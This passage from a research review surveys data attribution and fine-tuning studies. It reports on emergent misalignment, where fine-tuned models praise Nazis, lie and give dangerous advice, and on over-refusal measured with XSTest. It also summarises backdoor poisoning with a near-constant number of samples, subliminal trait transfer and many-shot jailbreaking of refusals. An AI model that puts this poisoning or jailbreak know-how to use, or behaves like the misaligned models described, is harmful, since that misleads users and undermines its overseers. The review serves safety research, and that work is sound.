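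Nayak and colleagues compared the methods with random selection, using 500 to 10,000 training examples. LESS did best on three of the five tasks. Random subsets usually did worse than selected ones when there were few examples, but the gap narrowed as the number grew, and random subsets often matched or beat popular methods. With another pool of examples, the two measures that need less computation often matched or beat LESS on reasoning, programming and maths. For one newer model, Qwen3-4B, no method of selecting data for the academic questions improved on its zero-shot score.

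The gains probably fade for the same reason as in long prompts, where a large random set already contains enough useful examples. Nayak and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation too. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved an upper limit on the advantage of the best subset over a random one. The main part of this limit that depends on the number of examples B shrinks in proportion to

B^(−1/d)

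where d is the number of dimensions used to compare examples. With the 8,192 dimensions of LESS, going from 500 examples to 10,000 reduces this term by only 0.04%, which can't account for the fading. With ten dimensions it would fall by 26%. The theorem therefore helps only if the examples vary in far fewer dimensions than LESS records, which Nayak and colleagues consider possible.

Redundancy also matters here. One selection rule takes the candidates most similar to any target question, while another cycles through the target questions, taking the candidate nearest to each. The first rule consistently did worse on three of the five tasks, possibly because it chose many examples close to a few questions and too few for the rest.

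Zhang and colleagues found further evidence that many examples are interchangeable. Two gradient methods, LESSER and LESS, ranked individual examples differently, but the total gradients of the sets they chose were more alike than those of random sets (a cosine of 0.29 compared with about zero). Across 60 combinations of model, task and budget, test scores with the two methods differed by an average of 1.3 points. Scores with LESSER and with random selection differed by an average of 2.6 points, so even using a gradient method instead of random selection usually made little difference.

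The benefit also seems smaller for newer models. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, fine-tuned four models on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. The table shows how many points higher the models scored with examples chosen by LESS than with random ones:

| Model | Academic questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Several languages (TyDiQA) | Competition maths (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
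| Llama-2-7B | +1.3 | +3.6 | +5.8 | +0.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | +1.5 | +1.0 | +4.7 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.6 | −1.3 | +2.0 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.3 |

Lin and colleagues' method gives more weight to target questions where the model already leans towards the right answer. It did best on the multilingual questions, beating random selection by 4.3 to 9.2 points. On MMLU, it ranged from 1.2 points worse than random selection to 1.6 points better.

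Gradients also reflect the wording of the target questions. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) slightly reworded or reformatted the target questions without changing their content, and ran LESS on each version. They measured the overlap between two selected sets as the number of examples in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 48% for Llama-2-7B and 40% for Qwen3-4B. For school maths with Qwen3-4B it was 13%, so two sets of equal size shared about 23% of their examples.

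To reduce this effect, Gu and colleagues used gradients from a single layer that responded strongly to the examples but changed little when the wording changed. They then combined the gradient ranking with a ranking by similarity of meaning. This raised the average overlap to 58% and 49%. On average, the resulting models scored only 2.1 and 1.0 points higher than models trained on randomly selected examples, so choosing examples more consistently added little benefit.

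### Deleting examples and doubling their weight

A more direct test of an influence score is to change the training data and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes several versions of this test. Besides leave-one-out retraining, researchers can retrain on many random subsets of the data and check whether the scores predict the results. With less compute, they can check whether a method finds the training texts that contain a given fact.

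Another test that needs little compute is to take the finished model and train it for one small extra step on the top-scored examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) used this test and found that examples chosen by any of several attribution methods affected the probability of a given sentence more than random examples did. The step barely moves the weights, so it is close to the very small changes that gradients describe. Retraining the model without the examples is a much larger change, and results from that test are less encouraging.

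Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on about 25,000 documents. They studied seven behaviours that became more common, including heavy use of bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored every document with several methods, including EK-FAC and a language model judge, then removed the top-scored 10% or 25% of documents and retrained the model.

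For most behaviours, removing the highest-scoring documents worked no better than removing the same number of random documents. Removing the 10% that scored highest for validating users' feelings did not make the model do so less often, even though only about 0.2% of the documents combined the word "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern".

The main exception was refusal, which became less common when they removed the top-scored documents. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the other behaviours but did not increase refusal. When they trained the model on the coding problems plus the quarter of the documents that scored highest for refusal, it refused more often.

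Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned most of the behaviours as part of acting like an assistant. Almost any fine-tuning on answers to users could bring them out, so no small group of documents is responsible. This would explain why every scoring method failed, but the scores may also have been poor. In a test where a known half of the data caused emergent misalignment, the half that EK-FAC ranked highest contained 71% of the harmful examples, compared with 97% for the language model judge.

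Luo and colleagues studied a narrower behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They calculated EK-FAC scores for 64,000 fine-tuning examples, using 300 target questions such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world. One example with a high score was a request for the social security number of Alice from *Wonderland*, with an answer explaining that a fictional character doesn't have one. An example with a very negative score was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", with an answer that confidently compared them.

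The researchers selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, each 2.5% of the data. They then deleted one group or doubled its weight in training, and retrained four models with one to seven billion parameters, keeping the training order the same. If the scores were right, doubling the weight of the top group or deleting the bottom group would make a model abstain more often, and the opposite changes would make it abstain less often. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of what the scores predicted. Using other weights, or changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead, also produced no consistent pattern.

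### Rewriting the answers

The same examples had much more effect when Luo and colleagues kept the questions and replaced the answers. In one version, every new answer declined to give a definite reply. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained:

| Model | Original data | 1,600 random answers rewritten | Top-scored answers rewritten | Bottom-scored answers rewritten |
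|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the answers to encourage the model to comply had the opposite effect, and changing more answers generally made both effects larger. Some of the extra abstentions were mistakes. When OLMo2-7B abstained, the question was unanswerable 77% of the time with the original data, but 68% of the time with the bottom-scored answers rewritten.

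Rewriting an example's answer can change a model more than deleting the example, because thousands of other examples may contain the same information as the deleted one, while the new answer may add information that the remaining data lacks. In the two-weight case, suppose the model already predicts an example's answer well, so its error has a small gradient of (−0.4, 0). Its influence score is 0.2, and deleting it should make little difference. If we replace the answer with one to which the model gives a low probability, the gradient might become (8, 0) and the score −4. The score then changes by −4.2, which is 21 times as large as the effect of deletion.

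The original score contains no information about this new gradient, because it describes only the effect of a very small change in how much the original answer counts in training, near one set of model weights. Retraining with 1,600 different answers moves the model well away from those weights. So the weak effects of deletion are consistent with the strong effects of rewriting.

An influence score can still help find questions closely connected to a behaviour, even when it doesn't predict what changing the answers will do. In tests on OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues ranked examples by the size of the score, ignoring its sign. Rewriting the top-ranked examples' answers as abstentions worked about as well as rewriting those of the lowest-scored examples. Both methods had larger lasting effects than choosing examples by plain gradient similarity, gradient size or the model's error.

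The bottom-scored examples may have been especially good targets for rewriting because many gave confident answers to questions that called for abstention. The team also tried choosing examples where the model's internal states most strongly indicated that the question was unanswerable. Rewriting those answers to abstain did little, probably because many already abstained.

The rankings partly carried over between models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top-scored examples and 49.5% of their bottom-scored ones. Examples ranked highly using the smallest model were usually better choices for rewriting than random examples in the other three models, although the size of the advantage varied. Scoring examples with a small model could therefore greatly reduce the compute the method needs for large models.

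Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. With the original data, the model's safety score was 84.1% on HarmBench, a set of such requests. The score fell to 41.6% when they rewrote the top-scored answers to comply, and to 63.1% when they rewrote random answers the same way. Deleting the top-scored examples lowered it only to 82.5%. Doubling their weight lowered it to 81.6%, although the influence scores predicted an increase.

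Rewriting the same answers as refusals raised the HarmBench score only slightly, to 85.9%. It also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, from 51.6% to 25.2%. Rewriting the answers to comply lowered the XSTest score to 25.2% as well. Luo and colleagues attribute the first drop to excessive refusal, but that can't explain the second.

### When the model writes its own training examples

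In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model gives each one a reward. Training then raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the others. The training examples are the model's own answers, called rollouts, so they change as the model changes.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause to test whether gradients could trace the behaviour back to it. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, first learned from ten ordinary training examples to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, some answers containing "QZXBT" received a large bonus. In an earlier experiment with a closely matched setup, removing the answers with the bonus made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points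 less common, while removing random answers had no effect. The answers with the bonus were therefore a real cause of the behaviour, and a good attribution method should have been able to find them.

The table compares targeted methods, which use the behaviour's gradient, with a ranking that uses only the size of the answers' gradients. In the first test, each method ranked whole training steps, and the figure is the share of its top picks that had received the bonus. In the second, each method ranked two answers to the same prompt, and the one containing the behaviour should have ranked higher than the one without it. The second test also corrects for how natural each answer was for the model.

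| Test | Chance | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps, best targeted method | about 9% | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Training steps, gradient size only | about 9% | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Single answers, targeted method | 50% | 48.6% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| Single answers, gradient size only | 50% | 72.6% | 52.4% | 73.7% |

At identifying training steps, every method did more than four times as well as chance, but gradient size alone did about as well as the best targeted method. If all the answers to a prompt receive the same reward, none is above average, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A bonus for some answers makes the rewards differ and produces a gradient. Gradient size can therefore identify the steps where training happened without showing what the model learned. Within those steps, no method did much better than chance.

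The results for single answers varied too much between runs to support any method. When Nautiyal generated new answers with the same model from the second run, the targeted method's result fell from 62.4% to 52.6%. Before the correction, the model's own probability for an answer predicted the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method. By then most answers contained "QZXBT", so answers typical of the model usually had the behaviour.

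In all three runs, Nautiyal found that the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to the behaviour's gradient (cosines of 0.11 to 0.30) when the behaviour's gradient came from real responses containing the word. When it came from an artificial response that began with "QZXBT", the cosines were close to zero or negative. The signal from a few important tokens probably gets lost in the gradient for a whole answer.

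Gradients have been more useful for choosing which problems to train on next. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, half of the maths problems had random rewards, which teach a model nothing useful. These problems made up 27.3% of those chosen with full gradients and 29.7% of those chosen with LESSER. In another test, only 11.8% of the training problems belonged to the target task, a number puzzle. Choosing problems with LESSER let the model reach random selection's final accuracy in 70% fewer training steps.

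## Which training examples change a model's character most?

A few thousand training examples about a single subject can change how a model behaves on almost every subject, although deleting the examples with the highest influence scores often changes a model very little. Some examples in such a set contribute far more than others. Researchers can use gradients to find the strongest ones to some extent, but they have not found a property that explains what makes them strong.

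### Bad behaviour that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't behave this way.

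The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% of the time on a set of 48, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model built for coding.

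Training data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote sets of 6,000 questions on subjects such as health, law, careers and car maintenance, with good or bad advice as the answers. Bad advice on any one subject had this effect on GPT-4o, and good advice did not. After learning bad car advice, for example, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

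Wang and colleagues explain this with personas. In its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, including villains and sarcastic advisers. Strengthening a villainous persona makes bad car advice more probable, which lowers the training error, but it also affects answers about money, politics and medicine. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal state into many separate features, and found a feature that responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to ordinary GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origins of similar features and found stories about villains and domination.

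Nadaf tested the idea during training. He first gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's internal state gave a small set of persona directions. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad examples cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the lack of wider misalignment isn't surprising.

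Nadaf also found that the same number of bad examples caused more misalignment when they covered four subjects instead of one, even after allowing for the effects of variety itself. This fits the theory of competing explanations. Bad medical advice could come from someone who knows nothing about medicine, but bad advice on four unrelated subjects is more likely to come from someone who means harm.

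### How unequal are the bad examples?

These experiments treat all the bad examples in a data set as equivalent. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on Wang and colleagues' bad advice about careers, education and cars, using 5,900 examples from one subject at a time. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, ten times per question. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers were rated as aligned.

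To calculate influence scores, Paulo and colleagues needed a gradient for "giving misaligned answers". They compared each answer's rating with the average for the same question, so that good and bad answers counted in opposite directions. This cancels out what all the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice. They then scored every training example using EK-FAC, removed some of the examples and retrained the model 12 times, with four random starting points and three orders of the data. These are the results for career advice:

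| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | 45% |
| Random fifth removed | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth removed | 40% |
| Least influential fifth removed | almost 55% |
| Most influential 5% only | up to 60% |
| Least influential 5% only | 20% |

With 440 answers from each of 12 models, a five-point difference is too large to come only from chance in sampling the answers. The scores also worked almost as well when Paulo and colleagues calculated them from half of the test questions.

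Each 5% subset contains just 295 examples. Even a random 5% caused slightly more misalignment than the full data set, and removing the weakest fifth had a larger effect than removing the strongest. Some of the weaker examples therefore seem to reduce misalignment when they appear alongside stronger ones, although training on the weakest fifth alone still produced a misaligned model.

Paulo and colleagues divided the examples into tenths by influence score and trained a model on each tenth separately. The more influential tenths generally caused more misalignment. The top tenth raised the misalignment rate by 20 points compared with a random tenth, and the bottom tenth lowered it by 20. One reason is that the least influential examples were also less effective at teaching the model to give bad career advice. A model trained on the bottom fifth gave such advice a little under 80% of the time,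 compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full data.

These results are more encouraging than those of most earlier tests that deleted high-scored examples. Rosser and Lee suggested that their deletions failed because the model had already learned the behaviours. In this case, the behaviour was rare before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning examples must have caused it.

### When the more accurate classifier is the worse filter

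Paulo and colleagues compared the influence scores with WildGuard, a model that classifies requests and answers as harmful or safe. It correctly labelled all the bad career advice as harmful, so they ranked the examples by its confidence in that label. Removing the fifth with the highest confidence did not significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing the fifth with the lowest confidence raised the rate only to about 47%.

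They then mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, which should suit a classifier better. WildGuard separated the two with an AUC (the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one) of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest.

The AUC compares bad examples only with good ones. If WildGuard reversed its ranking of the bad examples among themselves, its AUC would stay the same. But that ranking matters when a developer can remove only some of the bad examples.

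Suppose there are 500 good and 500 bad examples. Of the bad ones, 100 are strong and contribute five units of misalignment each, and 400 are weak and contribute one unit each, for a total of 900. The developer removes 200 examples:

| | Perfect classifier, no ranking among bad examples | Influence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Strong bad examples removed | 40 | 100 |
| Weak bad examples removed | 160 | 92 |
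| Good examples removed | 0 | 8 |
| Misalignment left | 540 units | 308 units |

Filtering by influence score removes eight examples of good advice but still reduces misalignment more than the classifier does. In the actual experiment, 96% of the examples removed using EK-FAC were bad, compared with 100% for WildGuard. The difference in misalignment was much smaller than in this calculation, probably because WildGuard's confidence is somewhat related to an example's strength and because the effects of similar examples don't add up. If the developer could remove all 500 bad examples, the classifier would be the better choice.

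### What the strongest examples have in common

Some of the most influential career advice was absurd. One answer told a landscaper who wanted to become an interior designer to spend six months watching home renovation shows. Another told a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential examples were often merely unhelpful, such as recommending a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. A well-meaning but careless adviser might make that recommendation, so it is weaker evidence of a bad persona.

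Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence score, so the ratings don't capture everything that makes an example influential. The length of an example and the model's error on it predicted very little of its influence.

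It is also unclear how much the wrongness of advice matters, because Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Their scoring may explain some of this difference, since models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, which they classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples. Wang and colleagues also compared whole data sets, while Paulo and colleagues ranked examples within each data set.

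The strongest examples differed between models too. Paulo and colleagues calculated scores for ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. For car advice, the rankings of most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains only part of the disagreement, and an example's strength must depend partly on the model that learns from it. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families. Scores from another model still helped to filter OLMo's data, but usually less than OLMo's own scores.

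### Influence on an internal direction

An influence score depends on how researchers define the behaviour. The usual method starts from particular answers to test questions, so it can favour training examples that share words with those answers. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that recommended buying a weapon from black-market suppliers and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. When the researchers grouped the most influential training examples by topic, the leading topics included legal terms, tax relief and food.

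Concept Influence replaces the probability of the answer with a direction v inside the model that represents a trait such as "evil". The behaviour to explain becomes

f = v · a

where a is the model's internal state as it processes a test answer. This number is larger when the state points further in the "evil" direction. The rest of the influence calculation stays the same. The method still uses a few test answers, but the words in them no longer define the target. For the answer about weapons, the leading topics became slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

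Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four data sets that were half good and half bad, covering insecure code, medical advice, political opinions and maths mistakes. A language model rated the fine-tuned models for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the examples with the highest Concept Influence scores lowered a Qwen model's evil rating more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions.

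Training on a small top-scored subset could also produce a more evil model than training on everything. With insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil rating of about 1, while training on the top 10 to 20% of examples gave a rating about ten times as high. Part of this increase must come from leaving out the good half of the data, so it does not measure how much the bad examples differed in influence. A Llama model trained on the same code did not become misaligned.

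The simplest version of the method measures how far each training example moves the original model's internal state in the chosen direction, without using gradients. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for the full method. The simpler version worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with political opinions, but sometimes failed completely to find harmful examples among the maths mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, even if learning to give wrong sums makes a model worse in other ways.

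### How surprising words spread

Surprise may explain why some training examples have wider effects than others, since surprising demonstrations tend to move a model further. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues tested this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), using 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords. One text about hurricanes ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also described polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion.

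They call this priming and measure it with the ratio

priming = probability of the keyword after training / probability before training

averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as other questions about colour. If the probability that polluted water is "vermilion" rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the ratio for that prompt is 100. Each keyword appeared in 110 texts, from plain facts to scrambled words, so the researchers could compare the effects of different contexts on the same word.

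The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave to the keyword in the text before training on that text. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in 1,000, and there was very little above that. The relation held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families, and it appeared after as few as three presentations of a text. It was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

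Sun and colleagues also took the 48 texts that caused the most priming and added intermediate explanations to make the keyword less surprising. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, although the models still learned the original text. This is good evidence that surprise is a cause of priming, but the mechanism is unclear. A surprising word may need a larger change to the weights, which then also affects the model's other outputs. Priming rose as PaLM 2 memorised the text, but the two were not linked in Gemma or Llama.

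The finding doesn't carry over easily to bad advice. Paulo and colleagues found that an example's error was a poor predictor of how much misalignment it caused. If surprise were enough, the examples with the highest error should cause the most. Their measure averaged the error over a whole answer, which could hide one very surprising word. An answer can also be surprising without favouring one persona over another, like the film review labelled "banana".

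### The same code with a stated purpose

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Models fine-tuned on these examples showed little or no misalignment on the standard questions, even though they had learned to write the same code.

The theory of competing explanations accounts for this well. Suppose a malicious assistant would put a security flaw in half of its programs, and a well-meaning one would do so by mistake in 5%. An unrequested flaw is then ten times as likely to come from the malicious assistant as from the well-meaning one, which is evidence of 2.30 (the natural log of 10) for malice. If the user asks for a flaw, both would provide one, so the evidence is zero.

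Dubiński and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational examples and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they surrounded the same questions with phrases about preparing a class and having legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed near zero with the same phrases. The phrases had hardly any effect in GPT-4o, where 0.3% of answers were misaligned. So in GPT-4.1, the stated purpose seems to have limited the misalignment to similar requests without preventing it.

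Nadaf looked for an effect of intent in the first step of fine-tuning. On identical code, a step on examples with unrequested flaws made misaligned answers more probable, relative to aligned ones, than a step on educational examples did, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared. After training, the difference did not appear in the models' behaviour. Models trained on unrequested flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on educational examples, the opposite of what the original finding would predict. Stated intent may matter less in smaller models, though Nadaf tested only one.

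Developers have tried to use stated intent through inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during fine-tuning that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on data that normally led GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler. Without the instruction in training, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when the question used a format from the training data. When training included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, most of the fine-tuned models almost never called themselves Hitler by default. But repeating the instruction at test time brought the rate close to 100%, and even telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona.

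### Traits passed on through numbers

An example can even change a model's character without containing anything a reader would recognise as relevant. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student chose cats more often than before.

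In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), student models trained on numbers from teacher models with a trait shifted their internal representations of images towards that trait by 5.44% on average. Students of a teacher with no special instruction shifted by −0.08%, so training on numbers doesn't produce the shift by itself.

The information is in small differences between the numbers that different teachers choose. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measures each token's evidence for a trait as the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with an instruction to have the trait and its probability without one. Five tokens per sequence contributed about 67% of the total absolute evidence for a preference for owls and 71% for malicious answers. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found that training only on the tokens where different teachers would choose differently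 preserved the effect, and that leaving those tokens out weakened it.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained student models with LoRA and found that traits transferred best when the added matrices were intermediate in size. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the context. One Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one.

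*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer when all the weights were trained. Its result may differ because it used much smaller models that had not been trained as chat assistants, and measured the probability of one word instead of counting written answers.

They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, but it was far weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the original training data both differed, only 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points. Training on the same numbers can therefore change one model a lot and another hardly at all, as with the bad advice that Paulo and colleagues ranked.

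Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only these frequencies, 40 to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. More of the signal in OLMo models must therefore depend on the prompt or the order of the numbers.

### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Adding good data may not reduce the effect of a few examples that plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too,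 the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the model's response to the trigger. Emergent misalignment has no trigger, and good examples can contradict it directly. Wang and colleagues kept the data set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. Since the total was fixed, this test can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number. But the 25% health mix contained 1,500 bad examples, and Paulo and colleagues produced strong misalignment with only 295 when there was no good advice alongside them. The models and subjects differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the share matters for emergent misalignment.

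Even then, good data may hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when they asked for answers written as code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. The conversations apparently taught the model to behave well in conversation and left its behaviour in coding contexts mostly unchanged. Wang and colleagues used secure code as their good data, so the model couldn't separate good examples from bad by context. This may be why they saw misalignment on ordinary questions when 75% of the examples were insecure.

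A test with recipes gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, one fifth of the total, contained poison. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a fixed set of poisoned examples had little or no effect on its own but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. When they held the size of the training set constant, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of poisoned data and almost absent when the data was all clean or all poisoned. According to the paper, a model trained only on poisoned examples can learn to associate the unusual behaviour with the task in general. Clean examples show the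 same task without that behaviour, so the model learns to link the behaviour to the trigger instead.

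## Can examples in a prompt wear down a model's refusals?

In 2024, researchers found that a long series of demonstrations in a prompt could weaken a model's refusals for the length of that prompt, whereas training examples can weaken them permanently by changing the model's weights. Some newer models resist such prompts much better, but researchers disagree about whether their training prevents the effect or only delays it.

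### Long prompts and the models of 2024

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral with prompts in which an assistant repeatedly complied with requests that it should have refused. Five such demonstrations had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. The surprise of a harmful answer (the negative logarithm of its probability) fell according to a power law:

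surprise = C × n^(−r) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, C sets the starting level, r sets how quickly the surprise falls, and K is the floor it approaches. Harmless tasks such as trivia questions followed a similar curve. Anil and colleagues took this as evidence that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to prevent without making models worse at learning from useful demonstrations. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 needed fewer demonstrations, presumably because they were better at in-context learning.

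### What a model infers from mixed demonstrations

A demonstration of an assistant answering a harmful request shows two things: that the assistant complies, and that it complies even when the request is harmful. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two by mixing these demonstrations with harmless ones, in which the assistant answers an ordinary question. They tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests, using 4 to 128 demonstrations in different proportions, and compared three hypotheses:

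- **Total count.** The model learns that the assistant complies with everything, so only the total number of demonstrations matters.
- **Harmful count.** The model already answers harmless questions, so only the harmful demonstrations tell it anything new.
- **Joint count.** Both kinds matter, and the harmless ones can either strengthen or weaken the effect of the others.

One experiment tested whether compliance depends only on the total number of examples by keeping that number fixed and varying the harmful share from zero to 100%. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, which rules out that hypothesis for those models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B hardly responded to either kind of example, so the test provides much less evidence about it.

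They then fixed the number of harmful demonstrations, N_h, at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones, N_b, and fitted this regression:

log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ ln(N_h + 1) + β₂ ln(N_b + 1)

Under the harmful-count hypothesis, β₂ is zero. A negative value means that harmless demonstrations make the model refuse more often. For Llama, β₂ was −0.178. Going from 0 to 31 harmless demonstrations raises ln(N_b + 1) from 0 to 3.47, so the log-odds of complying change by −0.178 × 3.47 = −0.62, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.62), or about 0.54. A compliance rate of 50% would fall to 35%.

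| Model | Zero-shot compliance rate | β₂ | Effect of 31 harmless demonstrations on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | × 0.96 (not significant) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

The theory of competing explanations predicts the OLMo result. A safe assistant and an unsafe one would both answer a harmless question, so the answer gives no evidence about which one is speaking. Dai and Patel suggest that in Llama and Gemma, harmless demonstrations strengthen the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. Alternatively, the harmless demonstrations may take attention away from the harmful ones, although it isn't clear why this wouldn't happen in OLMo too.

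The harmfulness of the requests in the demonstrations seems to matter more than their subject or wording. The trends in Llama, OLMo and Gemma were the same whether the harmless demonstrations came from general conversations, from questions that only sounded dangerous, or from harmful requests rewritten as safe ones with a similar sentence structure.

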